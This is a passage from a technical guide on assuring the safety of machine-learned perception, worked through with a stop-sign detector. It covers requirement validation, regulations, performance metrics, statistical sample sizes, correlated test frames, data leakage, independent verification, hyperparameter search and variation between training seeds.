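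The requirement should also state that the detector must reach the figure in each condition separately. A detector could score 0.95 in clear weather and 0.60 in thick fog and still average more than 0.90 if most of the test images show clear weather. The requirement must also specify whether the detector has to reach the figure in every combination of conditions, because that would take far more tests.

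Rare conditions can account for most of the estimated risk. In the study by Salay and colleagues, crowded scenes made up about 4% of cases but contributed nearly 90% of the calculated chance of a dangerous series of misses, mainly because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames and had to allow for a large sampling error. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes. A high risk figure for a rare condition may therefore be a reason to collect more data before changing the model.

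Someone also needs to be responsible for any condition missing from the list. The list omits snow and dirt on the camera, although the requirement on the detector refers to "any stop sign". The author can add these conditions, or record that the vehicle will not drive in them and pass that restriction to the designers of the rest of the system.

### Checking that the requirements are right

A model can meet all its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. Engineers call checking the requirements *validation*, and Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to do it.

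In an *expert review*, people who know the field read the documents and judge whether a model that met the requirements would lead to safe operation. SMIRK's team held a formal inspection in which reviewers each read the specification alone, from an assigned perspective, then met to compare findings. The inspection led to two new robustness requirements, one that the model identify pedestrians of any size and one that it identify them whatever their appearance. Reviewers are good at noticing missing topics like these, but unless somebody does the calculation, they are less likely to notice that detection in 95% of frames could mean missing one sign in twenty. SMIRK's reviewers also came from the organisations that developed the system, so they may have shared the developers' assumptions.

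In a *simulation*, engineers test a virtual system that meets the requirements in a set of driving situations. The result depends heavily on how they simulate the errors. If the virtual stop-sign detector misses 5% of frames at random, the vehicle will almost always stop, but if it misses one sign in twenty completely, the vehicle will run through junctions. Both detectors meet the 95% requirement, so the engineers should simulate the worst detector that the requirements allow. Unlike reviewers, a simulation can show how the detector, the tracking software and the brakes work together, but only in situations that someone thought to include.

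SMIRK's system tests simulated 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the car was travelling at 16 metres a second and the pedestrian started 20 metres away, running towards it. No improvement in the detector could have prevented that collision. The tests still count as passes because SMIRK's main requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to avoid every collision. The safety case for the whole vehicle needs to address whether that requirement is good enough.

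### What laws and standards ask for

Laws and standards generally leave developers to determine the numerical criteria. Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* that the latest safety standards for automated driving require both qualitative and quantitative acceptance criteria. They describe deriving suitable criteria for a machine-learned function as a challenge.

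The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also states its requirements in general terms. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A provider that declared a mean average precision of 0.90 would still have to argue that both the metric and the level were appropriate.

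These two articles do not apply directly to a stop-sign detector in a car, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's law on vehicle approval. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes new rules under that law. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement.

For road vehicles, the more specific document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, published in December 2024. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI system and how to argue that the system meets them. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. They recommend combining AMLAS with a standard for the wider system, such as ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

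In the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, issued in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a machine-learned component will operate and to record the requirements it must meet there. A team building a stop-sign model could do the same, but would still have to derive its own limits from the hazards on its roads.

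## Choosing performance measures and testing against them

Two of the performance claims in the 2020 example depend on testing. The first is that the measures suit the ML safety requirement, and the second is that the model reaches the required values on them. A team can get the first wrong by measuring the wrong thing, however precisely, and the second wrong by testing the model on too few signs.

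### Counting the different kinds of error

A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts, for each true class, how often the model gave each possible answer. Take the example of adults, children and trees from Picardi and colleagues again, and suppose that testers show two models the same 1,000 adults (the counts are invented):

| Model | Classed as adults | Classed as children | Classed as trees | Accuracy |
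|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| B | 950 | 0 | 50 | 95% |

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right, so the two models have the same accuracy, but their risks are very different. A vehicle's planning system allows for both adults and children to move, and it will probably slow the vehicle for either, but it doesn't allow for a tree to move into the road.

*Cost-weighted error* turns this difference into a number. The safety team gives each kind of mistake a cost, and the testers calculate

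cost-weighted error = Σ (cost of the mistake × number of times it happened) ÷ number of cases

If mistaking an adult for a child has a weight of 1 and mistaking an adult for a tree has a weight of 100, model A's average weighted error is 0.05 and model B's is 5. A third model that gets 980 adults right and mistakes the other 20 for trees would be the most accurate of the three, at 98%, but its average weighted error would be 2, which is 40 times model A's.

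The weights given to different mistakes are hard to justify, so the author should say how much they can change before the ranking of the models changes. Model A is better than model B whenever a tree mistake is weighted more than a child mistake, and better than the third model whenever a tree mistake is weighted more than 2.5 times as much as a child mistake, and few people would dispute either condition.

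A weighted total also allows trade-offs that perhaps nobody intended. With these weights, a model that makes 100 fewer child mistakes can make one more tree mistake and score the same. It is safer to set a separate limit on the dangerous mistake and use the weighted total only to choose between models that meet the limit.

### Recall, specificity and precision

For a single kind of sign, the confusion matrix has four cells. When a stop sign is present, the detector either reports it (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN). When there is no sign, the detector either reports nothing (a true negative, TN) or reports a sign falsely (a false positive, FP). These cells give the formulas for recall and precision, and for a third measure, *specificity*, which is the share of sign-free cases in which the detector reports nothing:

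- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- Specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP)

Testers have to decide what a "case" is. If they count boxes, true negatives have no natural total, because an image has countless places without a sign. They can instead count frames without a sign, which also matches the 1% limit on false detections.

The measures can disagree badly when one class is much rarer than another, which is called *class imbalance*. In this invented test, 100 of 10,000 frames contain a stop sign:

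| Detector | Signs found | False reports | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working detector | 90 | 99 | 98.9% | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Never reports a sign | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | Undefined |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy. A reviewer can spot this problem from high accuracy combined with low recall for the rare class, but only if the author reports recall for every class.

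Ashmore and colleagues describe handling class imbalance by weighting the performance measures, or by rebalancing the data by adding samples of the rare class or removing samples of the common one. Rebalancing can help training, but precision measured on an artificially balanced test set will be higher than on a real road. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues merge several rare wildlife warning signs into one class. This does not undermine a claim about stop signs, but the results can no longer show whether the detector recognises each of the merged signs.

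### Choosing a threshold

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots a detector's recall (vertical axis) against its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity (horizontal axis), at every confidence threshold. The invented detector from the previous section has recall of 60%, 85% and 96% at its three thresholds, with false-positive rates of 0%, 0.9% and 24%.

The requirements of at least 95% recall and less than 1% false positives define a small rectangle in the top left corner of the graph. If a detector's curve doesn't enter the rectangle, no threshold meets both requirements. This detector's curve, drawn with straight lines between its points, misses the rectangle. However, the area under the curve, a common summary for which 1 is perfect, is about 0.96. More than three quarters of that area comes from false-positive rates above 24%, which would make the vehicle unusable.

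To choose between thresholds, a team needs the costs of the two errors and the share of frames that contain a sign:

cost per frame = (share with a sign × cost of a miss × (1 − recall)) + (share without a sign × cost of a false report × false-positive rate)

If one frame in 100 contains a sign, the lowest threshold is better than the middle one only when a miss is more than about 200 times as bad as a false report. A safety team may not be able to give an exact ratio, but it can probably say whether the ratio is above or below 200. *Cost curves*, which Ashmore and colleagues recommend when the two errors differ in importance, extend the comparison to a range of weights.

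Ashmore and colleagues also complain that single measures are so easy to produce that people report them without explaining why they are relevant. To support the claim that the measures are suitable, an author should record the harm each measure relates to, the unit it counts (frames, signs or hours) and the threshold at which the team measured it.

### How many tests a claim needs

Once training is over, a detector like this gives the same output every time it receives the same frame. Running a test video ten times therefore produces no more evidence than running it once. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why it still makes sense to talk about the probability of failure. The inputs arrive by chance, so the probability that the model fails is the total probability of the inputs that it gets wrong:

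P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x for which the model's answer is wrong

Testers estimate a model's performance from a sample of inputs. The estimate is sound only if each kind of input appears in the sample about as often as it does on the road.

Suppose the team wants to claim that the detector finds at least a share p of signs, and it tests n independent signs without a miss. If the true share were p, the chance of such a clean run would be pⁿ, and if the true share were lower, the chance would be smaller still. For 95% confidence, the team needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

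pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

For p = 0.95, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.0513 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 signs. It needs 149 for p = 0.98 and 299 for p = 0.99. A good approximation is 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. Testing against the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 suggested in the previous section would take 14,978 signs with no misses.

"95% confidence" means that a detector that isn't good enough would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before the test.

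If the detector misses some signs, the team can still support the claim with a larger test. These are the sample sizes for 95% confidence:

| Misses in the test | At least 95% | At least 98% | At least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

The numbers come from the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method. For k failures in n tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value q that solves

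Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. In words, q is the failure rate at which the team would see k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. If the detector misses 3 of 300 signs, its measured recall is 99%, but q is 2.6%, so the team can claim only that recall is at least 97.4%. For an interval with both a lower and an upper end, the team uses 2.5% at each end, which gives 97.1% to 99.8%.

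Many people use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). After 59 successes in 59 tests, it gives an absurd interval of 100% to 100%. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. Although the paper is about language models, the arithmetic is the same for a sign detector.

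The team has to fix the number of tests and the number of permitted misses in advance. Suppose it plans 59 tests with no misses allowed, sees one miss, and decides to extend the test to 93 with one miss allowed. With this second chance, a detector that finds exactly 95% of signs would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A small test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that finds 99% of signs has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 signs without a miss, but a 93% chance of missing no more than three in 153. Passing either test supports the same claim of 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires safety evaluations, at a minimum, to plan for a sample large enough to tell a difference that matters for safety from noise. It also requires the test inputs to represent those in use, and the results to extend beyond the particular items in the test.

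Some systems, such as many language models, can give different answers to the same input. For software engineering systems built on them, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes repeating runs and reporting at least the average performance, how much results vary between runs, and how precise both estimates are. A fixed stop-sign detector gives the same answer to the same input, so repeated runs would add nothing, but repeating the training produces a different model each time. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) finds that 15 to 25 measured scores are enough for informative confidence intervals on all but the most extreme parts of a score's distribution. The spread of scores across trained models is evidence about the training process, and the team still has to test the one model that the vehicle will carry.

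### Why video frames are not independent samples

All the sample sizes above assume independent tests, but consecutive video frames are far from independent. In the validation videos of ImageNet VID, a standard data set, the areas that contain objects overlap by 94.4% on average from one frame to the next, according to *Pack and Detect* (2018). A stop sign that is faded in one frame will be faded in the next, and the detector will probably miss it in both.

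A camera that takes 10 frames a second, on a vehicle travelling at 14 metres a second (about 31 mph), records about 57 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres before it. A test with 10,000 frames therefore contains only about 175 signs.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. *Spatial phase coherence and its applications to masking and adaptive neighborhood sizing* (2026) uses this definition in radar imaging, where tests that assume independent samples wrongly conclude that two pixels of the same surface are different. For the stop signs, the calculation goes as follows:

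1. Let each frame's result have variance σ², and let any two frames of the same sign have correlation ρ. Different signs are independent.
2. The total for one sign with m frames has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of frames.
3. The average over all n frames then has variance (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).
4. The average of N independent samples has variance σ² ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives N = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

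With 57 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 56 × 0.5 = 29, so 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 345 independent ones.

| Correlation between frames of the same sign | Effective sample size of 10,000 frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,515 |
| 0.5 | 345 |
| 0.9 | 195 |
| 1 | 175 |

If the detector finds the sign in 95% of the frames, a tester who treats the frames as independent would report a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 2.3 points, so the true figure could be 93%.

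Testers can estimate the correlation from their results by calculating recall for each sign. If the frames were independent, recall would vary between signs with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A correlation of 0.5 would raise that to about 16 points, and the model would find many signs in every frame and a few in hardly any.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction, *clustered standard errors*, for language-model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. The correction depends on how strongly results within a group agree. If they agree perfectly, the whole group counts as one observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that this correction also relies on the normal approximation and can fail when the test is small. The exact method can't be used instead, because it too assumes independent tests. The paper compares these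 methods with a Bayesian one that models the groups directly.

Signs can also form groups. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice of groups should depend on how the researchers designed the sample or experiment. If the test team picked 20 roads at random and filmed every stop sign on them, the roads are the groups, and 175 signs from those roads may provide much less information than 175 signs from separate places.

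The simplest solution is to count each sign as one result. If the vehicle detects all 175 signs in time, and the signs are independent, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 98.3% of signs. This claim is much weaker than the one the team would get by counting each of the 10,000 frames as a separate result.

Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign at an airport. The detector examines 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. Under the safety assessment, the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations. If misses are independent, the detector can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

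To decide how much test data this takes, he uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two rates, and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the difference exceeds ε. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 0.001, which requires 26,393 independent samples. He notes that this number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution. The normal approximation would give about 6,800.

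Pai accepts that images from a moving aircraft are not independent. He uses the model that assumes independence to set the requirements but rules out using it to verify them. He argues that the requirements remain valid because they follow mathematically from the safety limit. This argument works only if the team tests the limit on whole signs as well as the limit on images. If the misses cluster, as they could for the stop signs, a detector that misses 10% of images may fail to confirm one sign in ten, a rate 500 times the safety limit. To test the limit directly, the team would need 14,978 independent taxi operations past a sign without a failure.

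### Data leakage

*Data leakage* occurs when the training data include information that the system will not have in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient identifiers. If patients who already have a diagnosis have distinctive identifiers, a model can learn to predict the diagnosis from the identifier instead of the symptoms. It will do well in tests on the same records but badly on new patients.

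Video makes it easy to leak test data into training. If the developers shuffle all their frames and put 80% into training and 20% into testing, almost every sign in the test data will also appear in the training data. The detector can then score well by memorising particular junctions. Augmentation causes the same problem if the developers train on a copy of an image with synthetic rain added and test on the original. They should therefore split the data by place, so that all the frames of a sign stay together, and do so before creating any altered copies.

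If leakage has inflated a score, the score falls when the developers split the data properly. In an invented example, mean average precision drops from 0.97 with shuffled frames to 0.88 with separate junctions. Ashmore and colleagues suggest looking for features that correlate surprisingly strongly with the right answer. Testers can also paint over the sign in a test image. If the detector still reports the sign, it must be using something else in the picture.

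A lower score on the verification data than on the internal test data may also point to leakage, but the verification data contain more difficult cases, and the developers may have picked a model that scored well on the internal test by chance. Comparing the two scores on ordinary daytime images alone removes most of the difference in difficulty.

### Averages that hide a weak group

An overall score mostly reflects the conditions that are common in the test data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a recent object detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and measured how many of the people in the validation images it found:

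| Conditions | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

Overall recall does not show how the detector performed in fog, because finding all 22 people there would have raised it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

With only 22 people in fog, the exact 95% interval for recall runs from 8% to 45%. If the 22 results are independent, this is enough to show that the detector does worse in fog than overall, but Herd and colleagues treat the group mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use in such conditions. The results may not be independent, because several people can appear in the same image. Herd and colleagues count each person as a separate trial but acknowledge that failures may cluster, for example among people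 in dark clothing at night.

Their method gives slightly higher estimates for small groups because it in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each. Recall in fog becomes 25%. The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the estimate for that group is 33%. They report a high uncertainty with that figure, and a safety case should never quote the 33% without it. The exact interval for one miss in one test runs from 0% to 97.5%, so a report should list this group as "not tested".

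Testing every group separately soon becomes impractical. The conditions listed for the stop-sign detector have 1,728 combinations, and testing 59 signs in each would take about 102,000 signs. The team has to choose the groups that matter most for safety before it sees the results, and report the number of independent signs next to each score. Otherwise it may overlook a dangerous combination, or keep dividing the data until some group looks good or bad by chance.

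Results by group also let the team correct for an unusual mix of test data. Suppose the detector finds 99% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog. If half the test signs are in fog, overall recall is 89.5%. If only 2% of signs on real roads are in fog, recall on the road would be 98.6%. The second figure is the better estimate for an average day, but on a foggy day the vehicle will still miss one sign in five.

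### Why a separate team gathers the verification data

Developers who choose their own test images tend to leave out what they left out of training. If the developers of the stop-sign detector set aside some of their German images for the final test, the test will lack British signs and road layouts, just as the training data does, so the score will not reveal the gap.

Picardi and colleagues also ask the assurance team to turn the requirements into tests independently of the developers, which checks the developers' assumptions and exposes ambiguities. If the developers count a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5 and the assurance team uses 0.75, the two scores will differ, and someone will have to settle what the requirement means.

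Separating the assurance team from the developers has a drawback, since the developers usually know best where their model is weak. They can give the assurance team a list of suspected weaknesses, as long as they receive no verification images in return. The assurance team should also use its own image sources and labellers. If both teams buy images from the same supplier, they may inherit the same labelling errors, even if they work independently.

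Independence is harder to maintain after a failed test. If the assurance team hands over the foggy images that the detector got wrong, the developers can train on them, and the images can no longer be used for verification. It is better to report that the detector fails in thick fog and then collect new foggy images for the next test.

Repeated attempts also give an inadequate model more chances to pass by luck. If a detector just short of the requirement has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, even with fresh data each time. The argument by Paterson and colleagues includes a separate claim that verification is independent of development. Evidence for this claim should include records of who had access to the verification data and how many model versions the assurance team tested before one passed.

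## Using training and hyperparameter selection as evidence

Developers may have trained hundreds of models before choosing the one that the assurance team tests. An author who cites training or hyperparameter selection to support a performance claim has to show what the developers tried, how they compared the results, and how much of the chosen model's score could be due to luck.

### What the hyperparameters do

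Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's prediction error into three parts. No training method can remove the *irreducible error*. *Bias* comes from assumptions that make the model too simple for the task. *Variance* is how much the outputs would change if the developers had trained the model on different data. For many hyperparameters, a change that reduces bias increases variance, and vice versa.

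The *learning rate* sets the size of each training step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss jumps around. If it is too low, training may end before the weights reach good values.

*Depth* is the number of layers in a neural network. A deeper network can represent more complicated patterns, but it can also fit quirks in the labelled training images, such as a labeller's habit of drawing boxes slightly too wide.

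*Regularisation strength*, usually written λ, sets the penalty for large weights. The training program then minimises

loss + λ × Σ w²

where the sum runs over all the weights w. With λ at zero there is no penalty, and with a very large λ the weights stay so small that the model misses real patterns. Dropout has a strength of its own, which is the share of the network that the program ignores at each step.

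For early stopping, the developers need a rule that sets the *stopping point*. Suppose that, without early stopping, the stop-sign detector's validation error falls to 9% after 30 passes through the training data and then climbs to 11% by pass 60, while the training error keeps falling. If the rule is to stop after ten passes without improvement, the developers stop at pass 40 and keep the weights from pass 30.

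Hyperparameters interact. A team that halves the learning rate may need more passes through the training data, so the best stopping point for one rate may be wrong for another. Ashmore and colleagues list the link between hyperparameters and performance among the open research problems, which limits what an author can claim. Developers can seldom explain why a learning rate of 0.003 is right, but they can show that it did better than the alternatives they tried.

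### Search methods and the records they leave

There is no consensus on how to choose hyperparameters. Developers may keep their software's default values, copy values from published work or adjust them by hand. Ashmore and colleagues consider manual tuning unfeasible when there are many hyperparameters, and developers then normally use a search program.

| Search | How it picks the settings | Record for the safety case | What a reviewer should check |
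|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A developer chooses each trial after looking at the last result | Every trial, with the reason for it | Are the failed trials there too? |
| Grid | The program tries every combination of listed values | The lists and the full table of scores | Is the winner at the edge of the grid? |
| Random | The program draws values from stated ranges | Ranges, number of trials, random seed | Did the developers fix the number of trials in advance? |
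| Latin hypercube | The program cuts each range into as many bands as there are trials and uses each band once | The plan and the scores | Did the plan miss an important combination? |
| Bayesian | The program fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries a promising setting | Trials in order, scores, seed, version of the search program | Did it chase small differences in a noisy score? |
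| Evolutionary | The program keeps the best settings, then alters and combines them | Each generation and the rule for keeping settings | How many models did it train in total? |

A grid search is easy to audit, but the number of training runs grows quickly. Testing four values for each of five hyperparameters takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs. A grid also tests few values of each hyperparameter. With nine trials over the learning rate and one other hyperparameter, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, while a Latin hypercube tests nine.

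Random search supports a simple claim about how well the developers covered the search ranges. If they draw 60 settings at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of settings in those ranges is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The claim doesn't extend to settings outside the ranges, and the developers may not recognise the good setting, because they see only its validation score.

### The best of 100 equal settings

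Suppose a team compares 100 settings, each of which produces a model with a true accuracy of 95%, and scores all the models on the same 1,000 independent validation samples. The models' scores will differ only by chance, but one will still score highest.

1. The standard deviation of one model's score is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points.
2. If the models make their errors independently, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.
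3. The best score is therefore about 95 + 2.5 × 0.69 = 96.7%.

With ten settings, the best would score about 96%, and with 1,000 about 97%. The best score rises slowly as the number of settings grows, but even a small search can make a model appear to meet a threshold that it doesn't.

Real settings differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average. If the true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.69 points, the winner will score about 97.4% and have a true accuracy of about 96.2%, so half of its lead over the average setting is real. The search does find a better setting, but the author can't use the validation score as a measure of performance.

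The assumption of independent errors makes the effect look larger than it usually is. Models trained on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult cases. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this for 20 models from an automated search for network designs. The models were 96.8% accurate on average, and an average pair were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 93.8%.

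These two figures are enough to work out the correlation. Each model is wrong on 3.2% of images. Two models disagree on 2.5%, so each is wrong alone on 1.25%, and both are wrong on the remaining 1.95%. The correlation between their errors is

(0.0195 − 0.032²) ÷ (0.032 × 0.968) ≈ 0.6

When the same images are hard for all the models, an unlucky choice of images lowers every score and doesn't affect which model scores highest. Only the luck that differs between models affects the ranking, and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.6) × 0.69 = 0.44 points. The best of the 100 would then score about 96.1% instead of 96.7%.

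The simplest fix is to use a fresh test set. If the team runs the winner on 1,000 new samples, the expected score is 95%, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over. A test set is no longer fresh once it has been used to choose between models. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the developers also use the internal test data to choose between candidates that all meet the requirements, so the winner's score on that data is slightly inflated too. Only the verification data, which played no part in either choice, gives an unbiased score.

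A team with too little data for a separate test set can use *nested cross-validation*. In ordinary cross-validation, the developers split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, then repeat until they have scored on each part once. In the nested version, they first set one part aside, run the entire hyperparameter search by cross-validation on the rest, and score only the best setting on the part they set aside. They do this for each of the five parts and average the five scores, none of which comes from data that helped to choose the setting being scored.

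Nested cross-validation of 100 settings, with five inner and five outer parts, takes 2,500 training runs plus five to retrain with the selected settings, while ordinary five-part cross-validation takes 500. It also measures the search and training procedure rather than the detector that goes into the vehicle, because each outer part tests a different model. For a large network, collecting more test images will probably be cheaper and more useful.

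### How much damage repeated testing does

Research teams have used a few public test sets thousands of times, so these sets can show how much repeated use distorts results. One is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by the original procedure and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

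Recht and colleagues argue that years of tuning to the old images did not cause the fall in accuracy on the new ones. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning. They lost slightly less, with each point of accuracy gained on the old images matched by a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Sampling error can't explain the fall either, because that error is at most about one point for a test set of this size.

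Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Like ImageNet's creators, they paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given object. When they built a test set from the images that the most workers picked, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. When they instead matched the original images' selection rate as closely as they could, it was 11.8 points lower. All the images in both sets had correct labels. A stop-sign team whose verification score is lower than its internal score should therefore compare the difficulty of the images before blaming the search.

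This evidence doesn't completely rule out harm from repeated testing. Recht and colleagues note that repeated testing could have raised every model's score above its true accuracy by a similar amount, which their method wouldn't detect. ImageNet's large test set also limits how much a model can gain by luck. If 100 equally accurate models were each about 76% accurate and made independent errors, the best score would be only about half a point too high with 50,000 test images, but more than three points too high with 1,000.

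Later work found more trouble, mostly with small data sets. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed searches from seven published studies. They separate two effects that are easy to confuse. A validation score that is too high is normal after a search, and it does no harm if the team uses the score only to rank settings. *Overtuning* is worse, because the search moves from a good setting to one that scores better on the validation data but is worse on new data. They measure it as

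(test error of the final choice − lowest test error of any earlier leader) ÷ (test error of the first setting − that same lowest error)

where the final choice also counts as one of the leaders. If the first setting has an error of 10%, a later leader has 6% and the final choice has 7%, overtuning is 1 ÷ 4, so the team has thrown away a quarter of what it had gained. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting.

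Schneider and colleagues left out searches that improved the test result by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unreliable there. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a choice worse than the starting point. The rates varied widely by study, from almost no overtuning in one to some overtuning in more than half of the searches in two others.

They also report a comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 data sets, in which Bayesian search produced more inflated validation scores than random search but slightly better models. This is a fair argument for using Bayesian search and ignoring its validation score. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes overtuning as an open problem with no commonly agreed solution, although some researchers suggest changing the split between training and validation data for every trial. In a study of 118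 data sets that Schneider and colleagues cite, setting aside extra data just for the final selection resulted in worse models.

The stop-sign detector's overall score is probably less of a concern than its score in thick fog. The validation data may contain thousands of signs but only 40 in thick fog, so a team that picks the setting with the best fog score is basing its choice on those 40 signs.

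### Variation between training runs

Training runs with identical hyperparameters and data produce different models because the program starts from random weights, shuffles the images and, with dropout, ignores random parts of the network. A *seed* is the number that initializes the random-number generator, so changing it changes the starting weights, the shuffling and any dropout.

Models that score equally well in an ordinary test can behave differently in conditions unlike the training data. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification*, because the training data and validation score don't determine which of these models the training process will produce. Their remedy was the *stress test*, which deliberately measures a model under such conditions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer,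 describes another check, in which Hinns and colleagues compare explanations for the outputs of models from the same training process.

An invented result for five runs of the stop-sign detector shows why the overall score isn't enough:

| Seed | Mean average precision, all validation images | Thick fog only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
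| 5 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The standard deviation is 0.004 overall and 0.08 in fog. A developer who looked only at the first column might discard seed 3, the one model that reaches 0.90 in fog. The five models were tested on the same images, so the spread doesn't come from differences between test sets. But if there are few foggy signs, part of the spread may be luck, and the team should retest seed 3 on new foggy images before relying on the result.

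Measurements on language models show a similar pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds in each of 96 configurations and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases the gap was 0.16 or more. The results were stable on the whole, as the paper concludes, but a safety case might depend on one of the results with a large gap.

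Variation between seeds also weakens claims that a change to the training helped. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from studies that had trained medical imaging models repeatedly. Between runs, the scores had standard deviations from 0.002 to 0.024 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then added this variation to the usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two models:

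SE² = SE²(test sample) + δ²(model A) + δ²(model B)

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, and each δ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the other two. If δ is 0.01 for both models, the standard error cannot fall below 0.014. If one run with dropout then beats one run without it by one percentage point, there is still about a 24% chance that dropout makes no difference or does harm, even with an enormous test set. To bring that chance below 5%, the lead must be at least 2.3 points.

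Sanchez and colleagues based their estimates on small data sets, with 16 to 188 test cases each. They expect the overall variation to be smaller on larger data sets but warn that it may remain large within subgroups. The practical remedy is to train each version several times. With five runs of each, the part of the standard error due to the seeds falls from 1.4 points to 0.6.

*SpanUQ* (2026) gives a good example of how to report such runs. It presents a small model, attached to a language model, that estimates how uncertain each passage of the output is. The paper lists the five seeds, tests every run on the same data so that the spread reflects training alone, and gives the mean and standard deviation for each measure. It also identifies which seed produced the main results. A safety case needs a little more:

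- the score of every run, including any that failed to train
- the worst run as well as the mean and standard deviation
- the same figures for each condition that matters for safety
- the run that goes into the vehicle, and how the developers chose it

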